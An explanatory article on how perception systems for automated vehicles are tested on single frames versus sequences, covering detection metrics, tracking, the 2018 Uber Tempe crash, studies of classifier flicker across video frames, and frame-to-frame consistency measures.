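# Temporal Consistency in Testing Perception Systems: Sequences of Sensor Frames versus Single Images

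## What is a perception system, and how is it tested?

A perception system is the part of an automated vehicle or aircraft that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Its sensors are usually cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its output is typically a list of objects, each with a position, a size, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian". A planning component then uses the list to decide how the vehicle moves. In an aircraft, a perception system can, for example, find the runway in a camera image during the approach.

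Sensors deliver data as frames, each of which is one reading at one moment, such as a camera image or a lidar sweep. Consecutive frames from one recording, in order and with their timestamps, form a sequence, or clip. A vehicle on the road always processes a sequence, but the standard scores for perception systems come from single frames. Testers compare the output for each frame with the correct answer and pool the results.

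### From the sensor to the planner

Autoware is an open-source software stack for automated driving. Its public documentation is detailed enough to trace how it would detect a pedestrian who steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of the car. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, two detectors run on the lidar data by default. One is a neural network, CenterPoint, which covers a square extending 76.8 metres from the vehicle in each direction. It outputs a position, orientation, shape, class and confidence score for each object, and drops any object that scores below 0.35. The other detector groups the lidar points into clusters after a filter has removed the ground. According to Autoware's *Perception component design*, clustering finds objects without labels, so it can detect something in the road even if the network fails to recognise a person.

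At this stage the pedestrian is a box with a label, and each frame produces a new box with no link to the previous one. The tracker links these boxes into a track, which is a record of one object's identity, positions, speed and class across frames. When new detections arrive, Autoware's tracker moves each existing track forward to the time of those detections, matches tracks with detections, corrects the matched tracks, deletes old tracks and starts new ones for the unmatched detections. The tracker also calculates the pedestrian's speed. If her box moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, she is walking at about 1.4 metres per second, which can't be determined from one camera image.

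A prediction module uses the lanes on a stored map to extend each track into the future, then passes the result to the planner. The planner's information about the pedestrian has therefore gone through several steps that depend on earlier frames, and an error in one frame may disappear or grow along the way. The tracker publishes ten times a second and fills in a predicted position when a detector's result fails to arrive, so a single miss can have no effect. Repeated changes in the class assigned to an object can do more harm, as they did before a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

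### Ground truth, IoU, recall and mAP

To score any of these outputs, a tester needs to know the ground truth, which is the actual state of the scene, such as where the pedestrian really was. Nobody has direct access to it, so tests rely on a reference. This is usually a set of boxes that people have drawn on the recorded data with the help of software, and sometimes measurements from a better-placed sensor, such as a camera on a drone. The reference has errors too, and *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) describes how it can distort a result. For instance, a drone may record a cyclist whom a truck hides from the car. The tester must then decide whether the car's system should have reported a cyclist that its sensors may have been unable to detect.

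The comparison starts with intersection over union (IoU), the area that a predicted region and a true region share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. At the common threshold of 0.5, the prediction counts as a true positive. If the predicted box were 20 pixels off, the IoU would be 2,000 / 6,000, or about 0.33, and the tester would record both a false positive (a box that matches nothing) and a false negative (a pedestrian that no box matches).

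Suppose the same pedestrian appears in ten consecutive frames, taken a tenth of a second apart. The detector places a matching box in six frames, misses her in four, and puts one box on a lamp post. Recall is the share of true objects that the detector found, here 6/10 = 0.6. Precision is the share of its boxes that were correct, here 6/7, or about 0.86.

Precision and recall both depend on how confident a detection must be before it counts. Average precision (AP) removes that dependence. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), a paper on landing aircraft, defines AP as the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the confidence threshold falls. Suppose the lamp post has the fourth-highest confidence of the seven boxes. The three boxes above it are correct, so precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.3. The three below it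 bring recall to 0.6 and precision to 0.86. The usual interpolation gives each level of recall the best precision reached at that level or any higher one, so the area is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.86, or about 0.56. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. If cars have an AP of 0.80, the mAP for the two classes is 0.68.

None of this arithmetic uses the order of the frames. Here are three detectors that each find the pedestrian six times out of ten:

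| Detector | Frames with a match | Frames without | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 0.6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.6 |
| C | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.6 |

Detector A flickers, meaning that its detections vanish and return between similar neighbouring frames without cause in the scene. Detector B loses the pedestrian once, for half a second between detections, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres. Detector C detects her late but then does not lose her. If their confidence scores are the same, so is their AP. Recall over a clip is the total number of true positives divided by the total number of true positives and false negatives, and these totals do not depend on the order of the frames. AP ranks boxes by confidence, not by time. Frame order also does not affect mIoU, the mean of IoU over classes, which is the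 usual score when a system labels every pixel rather than drawing boxes. Shuffling the frames, each with its output and its reference, would therefore change none of these scores.

Benchmarks differ in how they match predicted boxes to true ones. nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), its protocol matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground rather than by IoU, and averages AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The matching rule can change how detectors rank, so an mAP means little without it. In *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, switching from IoU to centre distance moved a camera-based detector ahead of two lidar-based ones on bicycles.

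The nuScenes protocol also scores only two labelled frames per second, while the lidar turns twenty times per second, so a detection can vanish and return between two scored frames without affecting the result. The combined score includes a term for errors in estimated velocity, but it averages those errors over boxes, so the order of frames doesn't affect this term either.

### Three ways to use the past

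How much the missing order matters depends on the system's design. The simplest design is a single-frame model, which computes its output from the current frame alone. Apart from random effects, it produces the same boxes each time it receives the same image, regardless of what it processed in between.

Adding a tracker to such a model produces a design called tracking-by-detection, which the pedestrian example uses. Only the tracker has memory. The detector's mAP doesn't measure how well the tracker bridges gaps, and the same tracker can face very different tasks with two detectors of equal mAP, as it does with detectors A and B.

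A multi-frame model takes several frames as input and combines them inside the network. Monninger, Dokkadi and colleagues (2024), in *TempBEV*, surveyed thirty such models for vehicle cameras and found two ways of doing it, with no clear advantage for either. In parallel aggregation the model receives a fixed number of recent frames together. In recurrent aggregation it receives the current frame and an internal state left over from the previous step:

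- parallel: X(t) = f( U(t−k), …, U(t) )
- recurrent: X(t) = f( U(t), X(t−1) )

Here U(t) stands for the images from all cameras at time t, and X(t) for the internal state from which the model then derives its detected objects. The thirty models used between 2 and 17 time steps, spanning 8.5 seconds in the longest case. A parallel model holds nothing older than its window, so a clip somewhat longer than the window exercises it fully. In a recurrent model, an early error can persist for as long as the state carries it, so no clip length is obviously long enough.

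Combining frames requires a correction for ego-motion, the movement and rotation of the vehicle or aircraft that carries the sensor. A parked van 30 metres ahead of a car driving at 10 metres per second is only 25 metres ahead half a second later. If the two frames were overlaid without correction, the van would appear twice. Models that work on a bird's-eye view, a map-like grid of the scene from above, apply the inverse of the vehicle's movement to the older data so that stationary objects stay in the same grid cell. The correction is harder in the camera image itself, because how far a point shifts depends on its distance. There, a model can use optical flow, the estimated displacement of each image point from one frame to the next, which mixes ego-motion with the movement of other road users. Monninger and colleagues ran part of an existing optical-flow network on pairs of consecutive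 images to extract motion, alongside a recurrent bird's-eye grid that covers a longer history.

The distinction between single-frame and multi-frame models is less clear for lidar. *CrossRay3D* (2025) merges the points of the previous nine sweeps into the current one before detection begins, which it calls common practice. A lidar detector listed in a results table as having no temporal component may therefore use half a second of data. In the nuScenes experiments with 1, 5 and 10 sweeps, using more sweeps improved both detection and velocity estimates, though by less each time.

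Among these designs, only a single-frame model with no tracker after it is unusual in driving systems in 2025 and 2026. Tracking-by-detection is still in everyday use, for example in the default configuration of Autoware 2.0.0, and *End-to-End 3-D Spatiotemporal Perception with Multimodal Fusion and V2X Collaboration* (2025) counts such pipelines among the strong and efficient baselines. Research on camera-based perception has largely moved to multi-frame models, and *OnlineBEV* (2025) treats reliance on single frames as a limitation of older methods. The two approaches can also be combined. Autoware offers several optional multi-frame camera detectors whose output goes to the same tracker.

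Most of the evidence on commercial fleets comes from what companies publish about themselves. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi operator Waymo, describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects. Waymo's later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), describes a move from many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for tracking cars, towards fewer, larger models.

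Some recent models produce a driving path directly from frames. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes images from several cameras at several moments, plus a history of the vehicle's own motion, and outputs a trajectory and a chain of reasoning. In the experiments of *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), its successor Alpamayo 1.5 received four past frames from a front camera and 1.6 seconds of motion history. If a model outputs only a trajectory, a tester has no boxes for computing mAP. Waymo keeps explicit objects in its model partly so that correctness and safety can still be checked separately.

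### Two meanings of "temporal consistency"

Writers on perception use "temporal consistency" to mean two things. The first is a property of the system's outputs. *End-to-End 3-D Spatiotemporal Perception* uses it in this sense when it calls for a continuous and temporally consistent representation of the scene. The precise term is output consistency, which is the degree to which a system's outputs change over time only when the scene, or the view of it, changes. Detector A in the table has poor output consistency. A system can have high output consistency and still be wrong, for example if it never reports the pedestrian.

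The second meaning concerns the test data. Testers often add artificial rain, fog or dirt to recorded clips, because real recordings of bad weather are scarce. In consistent augmentation, the added effect persists and moves between frames as the real one would. For example, a smear on the lens should stay at the same place in the image, while a fog bank should stay at the same place in the world.

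The two meanings are easy to confuse because a failure of the second can look like a failure of the first. If software draws a new random smear on every frame, the pedestrian may be visible in one frame and hidden in the next, so the system will detect her in some frames and not in others. The system then appears inconsistent, although its outputs match what each frame shows.

### The parts of a perception test

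Hoss and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, organise the field around a definition with four parts, which they take from earlier work by Stellet and colleagues. A test needs a criterion (a statement about the system that can turn out true or false), a metric that expresses the statement in numbers, a scenario that fixes the conditions, and a reference that supplies the ideal result. Moving from single frames to sequences changes all four. The thresholds in this example are invented:

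| Part | Test on single frames | Test on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The system finds at least 90% of pedestrians within 40 m | No pedestrian within 40 m goes undetected for more than 0.3 s |
| Metric | Recall at an IoU of 0.5 | Longest gap in detection, in seconds |
| Scenario | Unrelated street images | Clips of people crossing ahead of a moving car |
| Reference | A box for every pedestrian in every image | The same boxes, with times and a constant identity for each person |

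Providers of public benchmarks fix the scenarios, reference data and metric, but often their only criterion is that a new algorithm should rank above older ones. This ranking is a poor guide to whether any of the algorithms is good enough to drive with.

Testing on sequences also raises questions that do not arise for single images. One example in Hoss's checklist is a person's track that is complete except for one missing frame in the middle. If the tester matches frame by frame, the gap counts as one false negative. If the system also gave the person a new identity after the gap, the result depends on how the tester matches tracks. Matching only entire tracks pairs the person's true track with one of the system's two fragments and leaves a long stretch of it unmatched. Matching pieces of tracks pairs it with both fragments, and some test methods then add a penalty for the change of identity.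 If frames arrive so quickly that a single gap does not affect the driving task, the tester may reasonably count no error. Hoss also recommends judging a system by when it outputs an object rather than when the sensor recorded the data, because a correct detection that arrives late was not available to the planner when it was needed.

Most perception tests are open-loop, meaning the tester replays a recording and the system's outputs can't affect the next frame. Every version of the software receives identical data, which makes versions easy to compare, and the data can come from real sensors. Hoss and colleagues consider real recordings indispensable because simulation poorly reproduces how sensor hardware interacts with its environment. In a closed-loop test, the system's outputs affect how the vehicle drives, which changes what it senses next. If detector B loses the pedestrian for half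 a second, the car brakes later, the next frames show her closer and larger, and the tester finds out whether the gap led to a collision.

Waymo argues that replay alone is insufficient because the surrounding traffic in a recording does not react to what the vehicle does. This objection concerns tests of driving behaviour, and it matters less when a test only checks whether the outputs match the reference. Closed-loop testing also has a drawback, because the simulator must generate camera and lidar data that were never recorded. Waymo generates such data with learned models, and perception results from these simulations depend on how closely the generated frames, and the changes from one frame to the next, resemble real ones.

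## What does a score on single images miss?

Suppose two detectors process the same ten-second clip of a pedestrian at 10 frames a second. Each detects her in 80 of the 100 frames, a recall of 80%. Detector D misses her in every fifth frame, while Detector E misses her for two seconds straight, starting four seconds into the clip. A car approaches at 15 metres per second (54 km/h).

| | Detector D | Detector E |
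|---|---|---|
| Missed frames | 5, 10, 15, …, 100 | 41 to 60 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Longest run of misses | 0.1 s | 2 s |
| Distance the car travels in that time | 1.5 m | 30 m |
| Share of misses followed by another miss | 0% | 95% |

Braking firmly at 7 m/s², this car needs about 16 metres to stop. If detector E loses the pedestrian when she is 30 metres ahead, the car can reach her before the detector finds her again. A tracker that kept reporting an undetected object to the planner for half a second would cover all of detector D's misses, but only the first quarter of detector E's gap.

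Misses in a video are rarely independent, because whatever makes a detector fail in one frame, such as a low sun or an unusual posture, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If they were independent, a recall of 80% would imply a probability of 4% for two misses in a row, 0.8% for three, and about one in a hundred trillion for twenty. Since recall ignores the order of the frames, nobody can derive the risk of a two-second gap from it.

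### The Tempe crash

A system can also keep detecting an object and still lose what it knew about it. That happened in the seconds before the Uber crash in Tempe on the evening of 18 March 2018, which killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The most detailed public account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Its investigators used the car's own data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and where it expected her to go:

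| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
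| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

When the system first detected her, she was about 107 metres ahead and the car was travelling at 71 km/h. The system tracked her until the impact, so a frame-by-frame score that accepts any box on her would be almost perfect for these seconds. A score that requires the correct class would be zero, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Neither score depends on how often the label changed, but the changes mattered because of a rule in the software.

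Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. The class "other" had no goal, so an object that had just been given that class was treated as stationary. The sensors had followed the woman for three seconds when her class changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second would move about four metres sideways in that time, but the software ignored her movement and predicted that she would stay still, outside the car's path.

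The software needed the correct label as well as a steady one. Whenever it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, beside the car. Even the correct label would have been only a partial remedy, because Uber had given pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal. The software could predict that such a person would cross, but only from her observed velocity and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The NTSB isn't entirely consistent on this point. In one passage it says the software never labelled her a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk, but elsewhere it describes how the software handled people it recognised as pedestrians away from crosswalks.

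The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called "action suppression", for situations that required unusually hard or abrupt braking, because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but no alert told the operator that it had begun. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. By the end of it, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in such cases the software was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the pedestrian's movement, assuming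 ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB left unstable classification out of its statement of cause but covered it in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including the failure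 to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

The suppression rule suggests that unstable perception can indirectly delay a car's response to real hazards. If detected hazards often appear and vanish without cause, engineers have a reason to make the car wait before it reacts to any of them.

Uber changed several of these things before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second suppression in steps, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also limited its tests to 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

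Uber reported that when it replayed the Tempe scene in simulation with software from September 2018, the system classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This result can't show how much the retained history contributed, because the new software also recognised her as a pedestrian.

### Classifiers on neighbouring video frames

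One crash can't show how common unstable outputs are. Shankar, Dave and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this on a large scale in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019). They tested image classifiers, which assign a label to a whole picture, on frames from the same video that look nearly identical to a person.

The test videos came from two existing collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB, which show animals, vehicles and other everyday objects. One random frame, the anchor, was drawn from each video, along with up to ten frames before it and ten after it, about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Neighbouring frames can differ a great deal if the camera or the object moves quickly, and a classifier that fails on a badly blurred frame has not necessarily flickered. Four expert annotators therefore reviewed 71,660 pairs, each made up of an anchor and one neighbour. They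 marked a pair as dissimilar if there was significant motion, a significant change in background or blur, or a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, that was visible in only one of the frames. They saw one pair at a time, because people who watch a series of frames tend to overlook large changes. They then went through the doubtful pairs together and kept only those that a strict majority considered similar.

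About 81% of the pairs remained. The resulting test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, together contain 57,897 images in 3,139 groups. The annotators also added missing labels to 41% of the anchors they accepted from YouTube-BB.

The score, called pm-k ("plus or minus k frames"), uses the worst frame in each group:

- accuracy on anchors = 1 − (1/N) Σ L( f(aᵢ), yᵢ )
- pm-k accuracy = 1 − (1/N) Σ max L( f(b), yᵢ ), with the maximum taken over all frames b in the group around aᵢ

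Here aᵢ is the anchor of group i, yᵢ its correct label, f the classifier and N the number of groups. L is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so one error among roughly twenty similar frames makes the whole group count as wrong. For detectors, the researchers replaced each anchor with the neighbour with the lowest average precision and calculated mAP on those frames.

The final version of the paper covers 47 classifiers and three detectors. The median drop from anchor accuracy to pm-k accuracy was 16 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. These are some of the individual results that Shankar and colleagues obtained on ImageNet-Vid-Robust:

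| Model | Score on anchors | Score on worst neighbours | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 classifier, trained on still images | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 |
| ResNet-152 classifier, also trained on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 |
| CLIP classifier, trained on 400 million images with captions | 95.3% | 89.2% | 6.1 |
| Faster R-CNN detector with ResNet-50 | 62.8 mAP | 48.8 mAP | 14.0 |
| R-FCN detector with ResNet-101 | 79.4 mAP | 63.7 mAP | 15.7 |

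ResNet-50 classified 67.5% of the anchors correctly and lost 15 points, so in at least 22% of the groups where it was right on the anchor, it was wrong on some near-identical frame within a third of a second. For CLIP the share is about 6%. The detectors also made errors in locating objects. When the researchers ignored class and scored only the position of the boxes, mAP still fell by 11 to 12 points.

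Several checks suggest that the models caused most of the drop. The drop would have been only one to two points larger without the human review, so frames that looked obviously different explain little of it. It was also similar at 25, 29 and 30 frames per second. Video compression may have contributed, since the drop for ResNet-152 shrank from 14.6 to 10.2 points when the researchers left out one type of compressed frame, but that comparison used 415 anchors instead of 1,109.

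A small drop doesn't by itself show that a model is good. Shankar and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 directly on the worst frame of each neighbourhood, which cut the drop to 6.4 points, about the same as CLIP's. But its accuracy on the anchors was 36.2%, compared with 80.8% after ordinary training on the same videos, so the model had become more consistent mainly by being wrong more often.

These numbers may apply poorly to a car in 2026. The newest model in the study, CLIP, dates from 2021 and was far more stable than the older ones. The videos are ordinary web clips unrelated to driving, and no tracker smoothed the outputs. Shankar and colleagues also cite the Tempe crash as a reported case of flickering classifications leading to a death, but the NTSB's findings don't support a claim that strong. Their study is best read as evidence that a model can be highly accurate on single frames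 and still flicker often, as almost every model available at the time did.

### Why a similar study found a smaller drop

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied the same question at about the same time in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* and found much less instability. They trained 24 classifiers on frames from YouTube-BB and tested each on the five frames before and after an anchor frame, at 15 frames per second. Shankar and colleagues report that the best of these classifiers lost only about 3% of their accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away.

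Most of the difference comes from the definition of the score. Gu and colleagues measured a conditional probability:

- R = P( the neighbour is correct, given that the anchor is correct )

They calculated it separately for each distance in time, so a frame 0.3 seconds away counted only for that distance, whereas the pm-k score counts an error anywhere in the neighbourhood. If a classifier had a 3% chance of failing on each of twenty neighbours, and these failures were independent, it would fail on at least one of them in 46% of groups (1 − 0.97²⁰). If the failures always occurred together, the figure would stay at 3%. The best ordinary classifier on YTBB-Robust failed on at least one neighbour in about 9% of the groups whose anchor it had classified correctly, which is between these two figures and much closer to 3%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and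 frames, but it shows that their results are compatible.

Gu and colleagues also didn't have people review the frames. This can't explain their smaller drop, because unreviewed neighbouring frames include some that are blurred or changed, which should make the drop larger.

Both scores fall when a detector flickers, but they are poor at finding long gaps. For the two detectors at the start of this section, the conditional score for the next frame is 75% for detector D, because a quarter of its hits precede a miss, and 99% for detector E, because only one of its hits does. The pm-k score with ten frames on each side is 0% for detector D, since every frame has a miss nearby, and 60% for detector E. Detector E is therefore more stable by both measures, even though it loses the pedestrian for 30 metres. A tester who cares about long gaps has to measure their length, which can be done in several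 ways.

### What single images do well

Single-image tests are still useful, mainly because they cover more variety for the money. With a budget for 10,000 labelled images, a tester can cover 10,000 different scenes, or 100 ten-second clips at 10 frames a second. If the true recall is 80% and the scenes are independent, the standard error of the estimate from 10,000 separate images is 0.4 percentage points. If a detector either finds the pedestrian throughout a clip or misses her throughout, the 100 clips provide only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 4 points. Real clips fall between these extremes, but the hundredth frame of a clip adds less information than the first frame of a new one. Rare sights, such as a person in a wheelchair at dusk, are also much easier to collect as single images than as complete recordings with a label in every frame.

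The video studies show how much work dense labels take. YouTube-BB has labels for one frame per second. Shankar and colleagues needed about 19 human judgements per starting video to turn parts of YouTube-BB and ImageNet-Vid into a test of neighbouring frames. They still could not test detectors on the YouTube-BB part because it had too few boxes.

Failures on single images are also easier to diagnose. If a single-frame detector misses a pedestrian, an engineer can brighten the image, crop it or paint out the bicycle, and see which change makes the detector find the pedestrian. In a model with memory, the cause may be a frame from several seconds earlier. To explain what the car did in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, investigators needed the sensor data, the record of how the system had classified the pedestrian, the prediction rules and the braking logic.

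Scores on single frames also predict stability to some extent. Shankar and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between accuracy on anchors and accuracy on the worst neighbours, and Gu and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were generally more robust across video frames. Of two similar classifiers, the one with the better single-image score will therefore probably be steadier too. This relation is useful for ranking models, but it gives little indication of whether the better one is steady enough. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, moving from a ResNet-50 trained on stills to a ResNet-152 trained on video raised accuracy on the anchors by 17 points but left the drop in accuracy from anchors to worst neighbours almost unchanged.

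When no suitable video exists, altered stills can partly substitute for it. Gu and colleagues compared how well their 24 classifiers coped with neighbouring video frames and with ten artificial changes to single images. The correlation was 0.97 for small shifts of the image and 0.96 for changes in colour saturation, but only 0.65 for random noise and −0.10 for pixelation. The high values may partly reflect that the better classifiers did better at both tasks. Even so, shifting each picture by a few pixels and checking whether the answer changes is an easy way to get a first indication of flicker, and it is much more informative than adding noise.

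Single images work well for testing recognition, such as which kinds of people a detector misses, at what distance recall begins to fall, or whether a new software version performs worse at night. A test set with enough frames of people pushing bicycles across dark roads could have shown Uber that its software mislabeled them. But Uber would have needed to run the frames in sequence to discover that each new label also made the software ignore three seconds of the person's walking when predicting their path.

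## How can stability from frame to frame be measured?

Labels for every frame of a clip are expensive, so some stability measures do without them and compare a system's output for one frame with its output for the next. Other measures need each object to be labelled with the same identity across frames, so that they can show which object the system lost and for how long.

### Mean temporal consistency

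The best-known measure that needs no labels is for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. Objects shift in the image when they or the camera move, so simply counting the pixels that change class between two frames would be misleading. For example, if a pedestrian fills a region 40 pixels wide and moves 5 pixels to the right, her old and new regions share 35 columns of pixels and together cover 45. Their IoU is therefore 0.78, even though the network labelled her perfectly in both frames.

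In 2020, Varghese, Bayzidi and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Temporal Consistency Metric for Video Segmentation in Highly-Automated Driving*, proposed correcting for this movement with optical flow. The calculation has four steps:

1. The network labels the frames at times t−1 and t, which gives two maps, y(t−1) and y(t).
2. A flow algorithm estimates how far each image point moved between the two frames.
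3. The tester shifts every label in y(t−1) by that displacement, rounded to whole pixels. The result, ŷ(t), is the map to expect at time t if the labels simply moved with the scene. This step is called warping.
4. The tester computes the mIoU of the expected map and the actual one, and averages it over the T frames of the clip.

As formulas:

- TC(t) = mIoU( y(t), ŷ(t) )
- mTC = (1/(T−1)) Σ TC(t), with the sum running from t = 2 to T

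TC stands for temporal consistency and mTC for its mean. In the example, warping moves the first region by 5 pixels, so the two regions coincide and the IoU is 1. If the network misses the pedestrian in the second frame, the IoU for her class drops to 0. If the image contains ten classes and the other nine barely change, TC is then about 0.9, no matter how few pixels she covered.

Varghese and colleagues tested five networks on street videos from two datasets, Cityscapes and CamVid. On the first Cityscapes clip, mTC ranged from 67.5% to 79.2%. An older measure, the share of points that keep the same label for as long as the flow can follow them, ranged only from 85.9% to 89.6%. TC also gives a value for each pair of frames, while the older measure gives one for the whole clip, so Varghese and colleagues suggest running TC in the vehicle as a monitor that reports sudden instability.

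Within each clip, TC tended to fall when accuracy fell, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.97. The Cityscapes clips had no labels, so the researchers used the strongest network's output as the reference. On CamVid, which has real labels, the correlations were 0.72 to 0.97. These correlations describe how one network's scores vary over time, and two equally accurate networks can still differ in stability. On CamVid, ICNet and DeepLabv3+ both had an mIoU of about 57%, but ICNet's mTC was 70.5% and DeepLabv3+'s was 80.6%.

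### Errors in the flow and newly uncovered areas

Since mTC depends on the estimated flow, errors in the flow count as errors of the network. If the labels are perfect but the flow is off by 2 pixels, the IoU is 38/42, or 0.90, for the 40-pixel-wide pedestrian and 2/6, or 0.33, for a lamp post 4 pixels wide. mIoU gives every class the same weight, so lamp posts can lower the score as much as the road can.

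Some pixels also have no counterpart in the previous frame. When a van drives past a house, a strip of wall comes into view behind it. The previous map has no label for that strip, so warping fills it with a label from elsewhere, often the van's. If the van is 200 pixels wide and a 10-pixel strip is given the van's label, a network that labels both van and wall correctly scores an IoU of 200/210, or 0.95, for the van.

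Varghese and colleagues computed mTC with four flow algorithms. On the same CamVid clip, the network ERFNet scored 0.72, 0.74, 0.86 or 0.88, depending only on the algorithm. The researchers call the measure fairly independent of the flow method, but this is true only of the ranking. All four algorithms put the five networks in the same order on CamVid, and on Cityscapes the only change is that one algorithm swaps the top two. Because the values themselves vary, a requirement such as "mTC of at least 0.8" means little unless it also names the flow algorithm.

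A tester who knows the depth of each point and the camera's position can use geometry instead of estimated flow to match points between frames, at least for stationary parts of the scene. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) applied this to drone video. Between sampled frames, 30.25% of labels changed at the same image positions, and 26.24% still changed after correcting for the camera's movement. That movement therefore explained only about 4 of the 30 percentage points.

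### Perceptual consistency

Zhang, Borse and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation*, avoid flow altogether. They match pixels by appearance, using features from a network trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. For each pixel i in one frame, they compute two values:

- c*(i) = the highest similarity between pixel i and any pixel in the other frame
- c†(i) = the highest similarity between pixel i and any pixel in the other frame that has the same predicted class

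If the best match has the same class, the two values are equal and their ratio is 1. Suppose a pixel on the pedestrian's coat has its best match in the next frame at a similarity of 0.95. If the network labels that spot "road", the best match labeled "pedestrian" may be on someone else and reach only 0.70, which gives a ratio of 0.74. The published score first subtracts the average over the frame from each value. It then averages the ratios over all pixels, once from the first frame to the second and once in reverse, and keeps the lower result.

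The strip of wall behind the van causes little trouble here, because its pixels can match other parts of the same wall. On MIT DriveSeg, a driving video with a label map for every frame, the most similar pixel in the next frame had the same true class 94.4% of the time, and at least one of the ten most similar pixels did 98.9% of the time. But the search covers the whole image, so if one of two similarly dressed pedestrians disappears from the output, the other can still provide good matches and partly hide the error.

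Zhang and colleagues checked both measures by scoring the ground-truth labels themselves. These labels change only when the scene or the view changes, apart from mistakes by the annotators, so a good measure should return a value close to 1:

| Measure | MIT DriveSeg | DAVIS (videos of single objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-based consistency | 0.868 | 0.945 |
| Perceptual consistency | 0.985 | 0.999 |

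On the driving video, the flow-based measure therefore shows about 13 points of instability in labels that have almost none. A tester can't add these points back to every result, because the error varies from frame to frame.

A measure that always returned 1 would pass this check too, so the researchers also tested how well each measure follows known differences in consistency. They alternated predicted maps with true ones, which let them approximate the true consistency of each pair. On DriveSeg, the correlation with the true value was 0.58 for the flow-based measure and 0.74 for perceptual consistency with one network, and about 0.95 for both measures with another. On KITTI, where the true flow is known, perceptual consistency had the higher correlation with one network (0.86 versus 0.79) but the lower with another (0.68 versus 0.71). Perceptual consistency is usually the better measure,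 but it takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues expect it to need a modern graphics processor to finish a comparison in under 100 milliseconds.

### Gaps, fragments and label flips

Detectors output boxes, and the most useful measures of their stability describe what happens to one object over time:

- Label flips are changes of class between consecutive detections of the same object, counted per second.
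- Fragmentation is the number of times a track breaks off and resumes while the object is still in view.
- The mean length of continuous detection is the total time for which the system detects the object, divided by the number of unbroken runs.
- The longest interruption is the longest run of missed frames between two detections.
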